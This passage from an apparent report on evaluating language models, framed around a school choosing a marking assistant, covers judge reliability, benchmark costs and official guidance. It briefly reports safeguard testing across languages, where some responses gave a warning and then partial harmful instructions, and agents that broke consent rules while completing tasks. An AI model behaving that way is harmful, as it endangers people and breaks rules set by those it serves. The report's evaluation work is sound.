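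A repeatable score can still be wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. One or two runs were enough for a repeatable score, but averaging more runs did not bring the scores closer to human marks. On Brazilian essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. Yet all the models' marks correlated similarly with human marks, at between 0.47 and 0.56.

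Harshness matters most when there is a minimum score, such as the school's honesty floor. Calibrating the models against human marks cut the highest rate of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. Sunkavalli suggests using 30 to 100 essays for calibration. Switching model versions moved scores by up to 133 points. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes tested. The school could keep 20 comments to re-mark in the same way.

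The school should also vary details that should not affect the results. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) classified why 12 models failed at reasoning problems. More than one reason applied to half of the failures, but the classifier tested for the reasons in a fixed order and recorded only one. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common reason for 11 of the 12 models. A scorer who records why a comment failed should therefore tick every reason that applies.

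### Agreement within and between dimensions

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose that teachers and a model judge rate the same comments for clarity and accuracy, with these illustrative correlations:

| | Teachers' clarity | Teachers' accuracy | Judge's clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
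| Teachers' accuracy | 0.30 | | |
| Judge's clarity | 0.55 | 0.40 | |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The teachers and the judge should agree on each quality, and they do to some extent, with correlations of 0.55 for clarity and 0.50 for accuracy. These correlations should be higher than those between one scorer's clarity ratings and the other's accuracy ratings, and they are, though not by much. They should also be higher than the correlation between a single scorer's clarity and accuracy ratings. The teachers pass this test, at 0.30, but the judge fails it badly, at 0.85, so its ratings barely distinguish the two qualities.

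Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of it in human raters from as early as 1920. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme case among four model judges, all now old. The judges rated answers to 500 difficult requests for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and the ratings for most pairs of qualities had correlations above 0.93. The ratings also explained the judges' overall verdicts poorly, leaving about 90% of the variation unexplained for one judge.

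Asking about each quality in a separate request may reduce the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's test it halved the effect, although even before this change the effect was not clearly worse in models than in trained human markers. Feuer and colleagues found that separate requests changed the scores considerably but did not change the models' ranking, and concluded that scoring everything at once had not caused the problem.

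A high correlation between clarity and accuracy ratings may come from a halo effect, or clear comments may really be more accurate. The school can test for a halo effect by editing some comments so that only one quality changes. If a teacher adds a factual error to a clear comment, its accuracy rating should fall and its clarity rating should stay the same.

Such edits also help check whether agreement between two instruments is meaningful, since they might agree simply because both favour long answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that scorers blind to the quality being measured could still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

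The second instrument should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared scores from a nine-part empathy rubric with the overall impressions of four language models, and found a correlation of 0.75 across 50 conversations. But a language model had also applied the rubric, so both sets of scores may reflect the same biases. Overall impressions also couldn't be used to test whether the nine parts were distinct. The school would learn more by asking teachers who had never seen its rubric to compare comments in pairs.

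A model's description of itself is a poor second measure to check a score against. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a personality questionnaire with ratings of their behaviour and found that the two diverged. So asking model B whether it admits ignorance is no substitute for giving it questions it can't answer.

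Even careful instruments rarely pass every test. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's method to six personality traits of simulated users. All three of the method's requirements held in 68% of 360 tests. Respectfulness always passed, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are easy to confuse, did worst. A team with a similar result could keep the distinct traits and merge the others.

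### Do separate benchmarks measure separate abilities?

The same question arises for whole benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, approaches it with latent factor models, which psychologists use to infer abilities they can't observe directly. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, and f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, or factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each ability affects each score. The errors, e, are effects specific to a single test, such as confusing instructions. If two tests measure mathematical ability, both should have positive loadings on it, and a history test should have a lower one.

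Kearns fitted such models to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In the simplest version, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared and had the highest loading on 15 of them. Larger language models tended to score higher on this factor, so Kearns regards it as a stand-in for size rather than an ability.

Kearns then transformed the scores, because they flatten out near the level of guessing and near 100%. Kearns also included each model's size in the equation as an influence on its abilities. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to common-sense judgement such as spotting sarcasm, and to keeping track of several steps.

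Kearns concludes that including size shows the single general factor to be an illusion, but the apparent number of abilities depended mainly on the scale of the scores. Transforming the scores without including size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The final model predicted results on held-out tasks better on average than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

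The names of the factors are uncertain too. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that in this kind of exploratory analysis, researchers interpret the factors after finding them, so the interpretation is not tested against the data. All 19 tasks also consisted of multiple-choice questions from one benchmark.

Other studies suggest that tests of capability overlap heavily. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. Safety tests overlap less. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in 134 models' results on eight benchmarks. One factor, based partly on a test of truthfulness, had almost no correlation (0.01) with how strictly models refused requests.

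A long profile can therefore contain less information than it appears to. Eight tests of knowledge and reasoning may mostly repeat one result, and if an evaluator gives each of these tests and an honesty test the same weight, general ability gets eight ninths of the total. The evaluator could run fewer capability tests and spend the money saved on dimensions that a general score can't predict. The school faces a similar risk because its teachers gave adherence and pedagogical alignment weights of 0.40 each. If scorers were rating one overall impression under both names, that impression would determine 80% of the result.

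Correlation alone isn't a good reason to drop a dimension, though. Two scores can be correlated across thousands of models and still diverge for the one an organisation wants to buy, as accuracy and robustness did for one model in the original HELM results. The school also can't run a factor analysis on three models, so it has to look for overlap between dimensions in the hundreds of comments it has scored.

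### From test scores to behaviour in use

Before involving any pupils, the school can test its scores on a case where it already knows which comments are better. Comments by its best teachers should score higher on pedagogical alignment than comments from a model told only to mark answers right or wrong. If they don't, the definition or the rubric is faulty.

Predicting results in new conditions is harder. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) argues that rankings of AI agents by overall score do not carry over to unfamiliar settings, citing competitions in which the order changed between the public and hidden tests. Patel would judge agents by how well their rank on familiar material predicts their rank on new material. This standard is stricter than an average score, but it still compares test results with other test results.

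A model that can identify the right diagnosis may still fail to help real users, because a patient may leave out a symptom or misread the advice. Kearns cites a 2025 medical paper, also led by Bean, titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the general problem as

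B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the system in use, M is the model, S is what developers build around the model, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two clinical systems that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently, but testing the model alone can't reveal the difference.

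To find out what current benchmarks cover, two trained coders read the documentation for 16 of them, including HELM, TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions:

- clarifying vague requests
- letting users steer how the model works
- helping users verify the answer
- remembering earlier turns
- building shared understanding
- sharing the work of correcting mistakes
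- adapting to the individual user
- reflecting a realistic workflow

The coders agreed closely (kappa 0.87). All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for helping users verify answers. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under company policies, scored above 0 for letting users steer, with a 1. Data from real users did not guarantee broad coverage. Chatbot Arena got partial credit on four dimensions, but Arena-Hard, which uses a selection of Chatbot Arena's prompts, got partial credit on only one.

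Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models with four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Instructions designed to help users verify answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score on that measure from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. An organisation can't assume that instructions will fix a problem in one model because they fixed it in another.

The audit's zeros partly reflect strict scoring, because the coders chose the lower score in borderline cases. The researchers also picked benchmarks for their relevance and took all eight dimensions from one field, human-computer interaction. They collected no outcomes from real use, so they can't say how badly model-level scores predict behaviour. Their equation shows that such scores are not enough, but a score can still be informative when the surroundings stay similar. This is another reason to test with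 the teachers' own instructions and tools.

The audit shows that none of the four dimensions in the school's profile covers whether the model makes its marking easy to verify, which the exams office needs to reconstruct a mark.

A live trial can show whether the scores predict learning. It needs only one model, because the school can compare that model's comments with one another. Teachers score the comments, then record whether each pupil's next answer corrects the mistake. Suppose pupils correct the mistake after 62 of 100 comments that passed on pedagogical alignment and 60 of 100 that failed. That would be almost no evidence that the rubric predicts learning, although with so few comments the true gap could be as large as about 15 points.

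A bigger gap could also mislead. Strong pupils write answers with more to build on, so they may receive better comments, and they would have improved anyway. The school should therefore compare pupils who had similar marks before the trial.

### Whether anyone can use the result

Before running a test, the school should write down what result would change its choice. The extra honesty questions for model B are worth running because a score of 70 or above would make the model a candidate again. If no plausible score on a dimension would change the choice, the school can skip that test.

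A rubric can also fail to separate the candidates. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that design learning activities. A model judge's scores for the systems differed by less than 7% of the scale, and on several criteria every system scored near the maximum. Teachers' numerical ratings were inconclusive too, but their written feedback distinguished between the systems better. When this happens, the school should check the teachers' comments for criteria the rubric lacks.

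Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems built on language models. Representational harms include demeaning a social group or failing to recognise that it exists. Many public datasets and tools exist for measuring these harms, but no more than two interviewees had used any one of them.

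All 12 had rejected instruments that they considered invalid or too far removed from their own system. One found that many examples in a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests suited to the workplace rather than to casual chat. Half were uncomfortable using any public test data, because models might have trained on it.

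Scores were also hard to interpret. One interviewee described getting a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues recommend publishing typical scores on known data and explaining what high and low values mean. The school could score its own teachers' comments with the same rubric. If those comments averaged 65 for pedagogical alignment, model A's 60 would look much better than it does against a maximum of 100.

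Some interviewees gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to reduce. That makes sense for a team that can only adjust a system, but a buyer can act on a score for such a harm by choosing another model.

Useful instruments went unused for more mundane reasons. Some organisations could not send customers' data to outside tools, and others could not accept a dataset's licence. Some interviewees had no time to search for an existing instrument, so they built their own. One interviewee's company wanted a few dozen test cases that must never fail, as in software testing, and a large benchmark doesn't readily supply those. Several said their employers gave them little incentive to measure these harms.

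The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 potential participants but interviewed only one of them, and people who had struggled with public instruments may have been more willing to talk. None of the interviewees reported rejecting an instrument because its results were unstable, although this is a well-documented problem. Harvey and colleagues suspect that most instruments had already failed on validity or relevance before anyone considered checking whether repeated runs gave the same results.

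## What the evaluation costs and how to reduce it

More items, a second scorer and another dimension all make an evaluation more informative, and all of them take up teachers' time. The school can estimate the bill before it starts:

total cost = elicitation + item writing + rounds × (model runs + scoring + auditing)

Elicitation means the interviews and workshops used to decide what to measure. Auditing means having people score answers to check a model judge, so it costs nothing if people score everything. The school pays for elicitation and item writing once, but it pays for the rest again whenever a provider replaces a model or the school repeats the questions to see how much the answers vary.

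For scoring by hand, the time required is:

teacher hours = items × models × dimensions × scorers × minutes per judgement ÷ 60

Suppose two teachers each score 200 items from each of three models on adherence, pedagogical alignment and honesty, and each judgement takes three minutes. The work takes 200 items × 3 models × 3 dimensions × 2 teachers × 3 minutes = 10,800 minutes, or 180 hours, which costs $7,200 at an illustrative $40 an hour. Teachers don't need to score efficiency, because software can record price and waiting time.

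| Version | Teacher hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, scored by hand | 180 | $7,200 |
| The same, with one more dimension | 240 | $9,600 |
| 620 items, scored by hand | 558 | $22,320 |
| 200 items, model judge, 10% human audit | 18 | $720 plus computing |

An evaluation needs 620 items to detect a five-point gap reliably. Under the same assumptions, 200 items would detect a gap of about nine points.

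Scoring all three dimensions in one reading would probably take a teacher less than nine minutes per answer, but it might encourage the halo effect.

Elicitation and item writing take up a larger share of the time once a judge does most of the scoring. If ten people attend a two-hour elicitation workshop and retyping each pupil's answer as an item takes six minutes, these two steps take 20 hours each. The judge then cuts scoring time by 90%, from 180 hours to 18, but the total falls by only about 74%, from 220 hours to 58.

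### What real evaluations have cost

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, is among the more expensive to build. Wan and colleagues estimate that its queries cost at least $500,000 to produce. OpenAI reported that about five people reviewed each task during its creation, but not how long the reviews took, so Wan and colleagues used the average time reviewers spent on a model's finished work, 109 minutes. For each occupation, they multiplied 30 tasks by five reviews, 109 minutes and the average wage. The total across occupations was $566,296. This excludes the time spent drafting tasks, so the real cost was probably higher. They rate their confidence in the estimate as low to medium.

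That works out at about $430 per task. Their own synthetic queries cost less than 50 cents each, and the full set, with at least 50 queries for each of 43 occupations, cost under $1,000. But GDPval better tests work that involves several turns, tools or web search. Its tasks also require finished products, such as a legal brief, where a synthetic query might require only legal research. Within an occupation, the model rankings from the two sets had an average correlation of 0.67.

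Long answers are also expensive to score. At the school's wage, a 109-minute review would cost about $73, compared with $2 for a three-minute judgement. If each judgement covered a whole lesson plan and took 30 minutes, the teachers would need 1,800 hours instead of 180.

Computing costs little when answers are short. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $75 per million of output. At those prices, 600 answers, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would cost about $40. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more.

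AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, cost far more to run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The average evaluation cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, a test of web browsing. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They also had to discard one agent's results, which they had already paid for, after finding that its instructions contained examples from the test.

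More recent costs are similar. The first three rows below come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which collected costs for three leading models in June 2026. The last row comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which tested 14 models.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Cost of one pass per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 500 | $715–$935 |
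| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing faults that involve images | 517 | $641–$2,270 |
| GAIA | Answering questions with web search and other tools | 165 | $122–$1,305 |
| BABA-Bench | Helping patients obtain care | 47 | $9–$257 |

Published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the cost of runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from the runs' logs. One run was published as costing $489.29 but came to $41.76, apparently because the original figure counted stored text twice. Other figures used prices five times as high as the current ones. An organisation that scores efficiency should therefore record how many tokens each model uses and calculate every model's cost at current prices.

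### Using fewer items

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how small a benchmark can get before it ranks models in the wrong order. They called a subset of questions reliable for models a given number of points apart if it ranked them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, no method of choosing ten questions was reliable for models 3.5 points apart. For models two points apart, ten questions gave the right order at most 65% of the time, while 500 could do so more than 90% of the time.

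Separating similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods. Those methods also need other models' past results on the same questions, which the school doesn't have for the questions it wrote itself. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that a simple method based on random selection did best when results from only a few models were available. The school can therefore choose its subset at random.

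*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that agents had solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, since these tasks best distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. In the hardest test of ranking, the best selection method still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

The subsets were much worse at predicting scores than at ranking agents. The best method explained between 54% and 90% of the variation in scores on the full evaluation, depending on which agents Ndzomga held back for testing. This matters when a model must reach a minimum score, because a subset might show that model A is more honest than model B without showing whether B reaches the required 70.

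Choosing tasks by difficulty can also distort the estimated running cost. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 per attempt on average, compared with $2.59 for medium tasks. Estimates based only on medium tasks were about 20% too low. Measuring cost on a separate random sample almost eliminated the error on this benchmark.

### Dropping weak candidates early

In successive halving, an evaluator spends a small, equal amount on each candidate, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats with the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with existing results from 34 agent runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks. Testing every agent on every task would have cost $5,399.89. Successive halving reached their target for $353.62, about 7% of that. Testing every agent on randomly chosen tasks cost $755.98.

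The target was lenient because the method only had to choose, 80% of the time, an affordable agent whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the best affordable one. With only 48 tasks, the statistical test can't distinguish agents less than 12.5 points apart, even in the most favourable case. One agent counted as tied with the leader although it scored 14.6 points lower. With a quarter of the full budget, the method picked the actual top scorer only 60.5% of the time, though its choices were on average only 1.4 points less accurate than the top scorer.

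The 6.6% figure also applies only if the evaluator knows each task's cost in advance. Successive halving was the cheapest or joint cheapest method on all seven benchmarks when these costs were known, but the cheapest on only four when they were not.

The school would save less this way because it has only three candidates. If it scored all three on 100 items, dropped one and scored the other two on the remaining 100, it would need 150 teacher hours instead of 180. It could also drop the wrong model. With equal weights, A has the lowest overall score, so the school would drop it, even though its fuller analysis favours A. It is safer to drop a model only when it clearly misses a floor or another model beats it on every dimension.

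### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues save money within each task by predicting, before an agent finishes, whether it will succeed. They train two classifiers on other agents' past runs on the same benchmark, one to recognise likely successes and the other likely failures. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, they stop the run and record the prediction as the result.

On SWE-bench Verified, this eliminated 26% of the agents' steps and changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. A lower confidence threshold eliminated 63% of steps but changed the rates by 4.1 points. Savings were smaller on another benchmark when the training data contained no runs with the same surrounding software.

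The method requires a large collection of past runs, so it suits a public benchmark better than a school's own test. It also saves nothing on single comments. But the school could stop a simulated tutoring conversation once the model had written the pupil's whole essay, because nothing the model did later would undo that failure.

### Combining many machine scores with a few human ones

A 10% audit does not make a judge's 200 scores as informative as 200 human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for their combined value:

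effective human scores = human scores ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − human scores ÷ all answers)]

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. The formula applies to prediction-powered inference, the family of corrections that includes PPI++, and assumes that people score a random sample of the answers.

The school's audit covers 20 of each model's 200 answers on each dimension. If ρ² is 0.4, the effective number of scores is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 31. A pass rate near 75% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 6 points if teachers had scored all 200 answers. The 18-hour version therefore takes much less time but is also much less precise.

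Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per model and dimension, and never fewer than 15. Following that advice would lengthen the audit to 27 hours and raise its cost to $1,080. The judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, but below about 0.2 the school should rely on the human scores alone. The school should apply the correction even when agreement looks high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass/fail scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time.

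Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human scores to buy. If ρ² is 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human scores takes 65 human scores and 2,000 machine scores, or 100 human scores and 400 machine scores. Matching that precision takes at least 60 human scores, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7), however many machine scores are used.

The version with the fewest human scores isn't necessarily the cheapest, because somebody has to write the extra items. At six minutes per item, the school would compare these totals for item writing and human scoring:

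| Items | Human-scored answers per model | Item writing | Human scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 20 hours | 180 hours | 200 hours |
| 400 | 100 | 40 hours | 90 hours | 130 hours |
| 2,000 | 65 | 200 hours | 58.5 hours | 258.5 hours |

Teachers should spend more of their time on the dimensions where the model judge is weak. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Dividing human effort this way saves only a modest amount. In Kim's examples, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge was much better on one dimension than another, but barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

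Adding more model judges is a poor substitute for asking people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning. The panel reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item only about as accurately as two to four human verdicts would have. Li and colleagues estimated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most about four human verdicts per item, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

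### Savings that lose a dimension

Researchers usually test these methods by checking that the overall ranking of models stays the same, but this doesn't show whether the ranking on each dimension does too. A question helps to reproduce the overall ranking if strong models pass it and weak ones fail. If a generally strong model guesses at a question and a weaker one answers that it doesn't know, an honesty test should favor the weaker model, which contradicts the overall ranking. A method tuned to that ranking will tend to discard the question, even though an honesty test needs questions like it.

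*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) analysed the results of 49 leading models on 31 benchmarks and found about seven effective dimensions. Across models of all sizes, one general factor dominated, and the other dimensions became visible among the leading models. A subset of benchmarks chosen to separate large models from small ones may therefore miss the differences between the few good models a buyer is considering.

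A single ranking can obscure how models compare on other dimensions, as BABA-Bench shows. The benchmark tests whether agents obtain care for patients and whether they follow rules along the way, such as getting consent before sharing records. Claude Opus 5 achieved all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. When Vasudevan and colleagues counted only runs that also followed the rules, both scored 52.5%. A subset tuned to preserve the ranking by outcome would keep Opus well ahead and could miss the tie. Stopping a run as soon as success looks likely could also miss a rule the agent would have broken later.

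The school can keep enough items in every dimension by setting a minimum for each and sampling each separately. If it halved its 100 factual questions, model B's guessing rate would be based on only about 12 answers. *EffiEval* (2025) chooses items for broad coverage, which helps, but very small subsets of difficult benchmarks still did not consistently cover all the relevant capabilities.

### Who can afford it and where to start

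A large developer can pay for something like GDPval. The university researchers who built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had money from foundations and free computing credits from OpenAI. Ndzomga warns that such costs exclude independent researchers and small laboratories. A school can afford a small evaluation of short answers if it can spare the teachers, whose time costs far more than the computing.

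A small organisation could start like this:

1. Use published results and prices to choose no more than three candidates.
2. Read a few answers from each, to find faulty items before paying for a full set.
3. Test any dimension that has a floor, and drop models that clearly fail.
4. Choose 30 items at random, give the same ones to every remaining model, and have two people score the answers by hand.
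5. If the result is close and the difference matters, add more items and consider a judge.

With three models and three human-scored dimensions, the fourth step takes 27 hours. If the items are a random sample of the full set and nobody uses the scores to adjust the judge, evaluators can later use the same scores to audit the judge.

Thirty items will reveal only large differences. In one of Arawjo's examples, a student compares eight sets of instructions for a small model. Choosing the highest scorer on 20 items picked the wrong set 43% of the time. A careful statistical test ruled out even the worst set in only 3% of trials with 20 items, but in 97% with 80 items. The school has three pairs of models to compare rather than 28 pairs of instruction sets, so it may need fewer items. Scoring 80 items by hand would take 72 hours.

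Moving from 200 items to 620 would cost the school another $15,120 in scoring time and reduce the smallest gap it can reliably detect from about nine points to five. If a gap of five to nine points would not change its choice, the school could instead use the money to have teachers check the chosen model's marking.

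## Why these evaluations are hard to standardise

Scoring 200 items by hand costs the school $7,200 in teachers' time, so a neighbouring school might ask to borrow its evaluation rather than pay for a new one. Suppose this second school teaches the same age group but uses a different exam board, and its teachers want feedback to stop at a hint. How much it can borrow depends on which part of the evaluation it wants:

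| Part | Can the second school use it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Yes | "Item" and "floor" can mean the same thing in both schools |
| Process | Yes | Both need to consult stakeholders, write definitions and pilot a rubric |
| Documentation | Yes | Both need to know which version of a model wrote the answers |
| Instruments | Some | The guessing rate works in both, but the rubric for pedagogical alignment would fail the hints the second school wants |
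| Items | Some | The syllabuses share many facts, but the boards' marking schemes differ |
| Pass marks | Rarely | The honesty floor depends on how many wrong answers a school's own teachers can catch |

The first three parts transfer easily because they don't define a good answer. The other three contain judgements about teaching that the second school may not share. A shared pass mark makes sense mainly where an outside rule binds both schools. For example, if the law forbids marking pupils down for their ethnicity, both schools could use the same test for this bias and the same limit.

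Evaluators do not yet share even a vocabulary. Shrivastava and Aoyagui's definition of robustness excludes deliberate attacks. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) uses "robustness to jailbreaking", which is resistance to deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards, as a test category. A buyer who saw a robustness score of 85 in two reports could be looking at unrelated results.

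People also use the word "evaluation" in different senses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide uses it for a single set of test tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole activity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out the elements of an evaluation and how they relate, partly because governments may otherwise rely on incomplete or selectively reported results.

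### Comparability against relevance

The more closely an evaluation fits one deployment setting, the harder it is to compare its results with anyone else's. Schwartz and colleagues observe that participatory, local methods give rich insights, but their results are often fragmented and hard to compare across sites. By contrast, HELM used the same generic prompts for every model.

The school loses little by choosing relevance over comparability for its own purchase. It needs to test A, B and C in the same way, but its tests don't have to match another school's. Comparability between organisations matters more to an exam board that oversees hundreds of schools, to a provider whose customers each demand a different test, and to a small school that can't afford its own evaluation.

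As a compromise, the two schools could share a common core of 100 factual questions and each add 100 items based on its own marking. But on the assumptions used earlier, 100 items can reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points between two models, while 200 can detect a gap of about nine. Each school would therefore measure the part that matters most to it less precisely, unless it paid for more items.

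### One test in ten languages

In an exercise published in January 2026, Vij and colleagues used a single test in many settings. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise, with official bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They wanted to develop a common method for testing safeguards across languages and to find out how well a model judge worked in each.

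The evaluation started with 699 English prompts from three existing datasets, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. People and translation software translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages have only part of the set.

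Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both now old. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Each participating body then had people annotate responses in one to three languages and explain where they disagreed with the judge model.

Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but the results for every language were within roughly 10% to 15% of those for English. Vij and colleagues found the judge promising as a first check but thought human reviewers were still needed, especially where harm was subtle or a response contained mixed signals. For instance, some responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili opened with a warning and then gave partial instructions for the harmful act.

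Translating the prompts literally was not enough. English names left in translated prompts mixed the languages, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere might not know. Responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi also tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite. The exercise defined its refusal rate as the share of responses that explicitly refused, so it may have missed more refusals in those languages. The annotators also needed a new "not applicable" label for responses that fitted neither verdict.

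Adapting a prompt to another language makes it a better test in that language but a less exact copy of the original. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence would be hard to achieve even if they rewrote every prompt from scratch. A gap between Japanese and English results might therefore come from the model, the translation or the annotators, and most languages had few annotators. The main results also rest on a single run per language, though the team was satisfied with the consistency of repeated runs in English and Japanese.

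### What official guidance covers

Official work has concentrated on process and documentation. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft, written mainly for technical staff, gives voluntary advice on tests scored by software or a model judge. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until March 31, and its list of announcements showed no final version by early December.

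The Network's guide builds on that draft. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It published preliminary points of agreement in February 2026 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The guide, its first, was ready by the time members met in Seoul in July (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

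Most of the school's work falls outside the guide's scope. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, so it doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes assessments that need experts and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Those tendencies include whether a model guesses when it lacks the information to answer, and whether it follows a marking scheme that differs from how it would otherwise mark.

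The Network gives a good reason not to treat this narrow scope as a definition of evaluation. Teams that decide to automate their scoring come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily. The Network therefore advises teams to treat automation as a separate decision, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. At the school, checking whether a comment is under 50 words would be easier to automate than judging whether it builds on the pupil's idea, but the school would learn little about teaching from it.

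Some of the advice needs adjusting for a small test. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. With 200 items, the school would have only 40 to 60 for the final result, too few to detect even a 12-point gap reliably. The Network acknowledges that the proportions are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. A school that uses its teachers' ordinary instructions has little to tune, so a small pilot is enough.

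NIST took a more flexible approach in August 2026 with another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Each assessment puts a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example, and its comment period closed on October 6.

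Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. The second column shows how the school might carry them out:

| Stage | At the school |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | State that the evaluation will choose a teaching assistant, and collect stakeholders' concerns |
| Define and construct | Write the working definitions, rubrics and items |
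| Apply and measure | Have the three models comment on the same pupils' answers, and score the comments |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Compare the profiles, test the weights and ask what the scores fail to show |

Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves of having no standard list of tests. Organisations can become skilled at proving they completed an assessment without checking whether they assessed the right risk. The draft discusses Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Marks would ask any evaluators what they were trying to learn, why they used those measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what they left untested.

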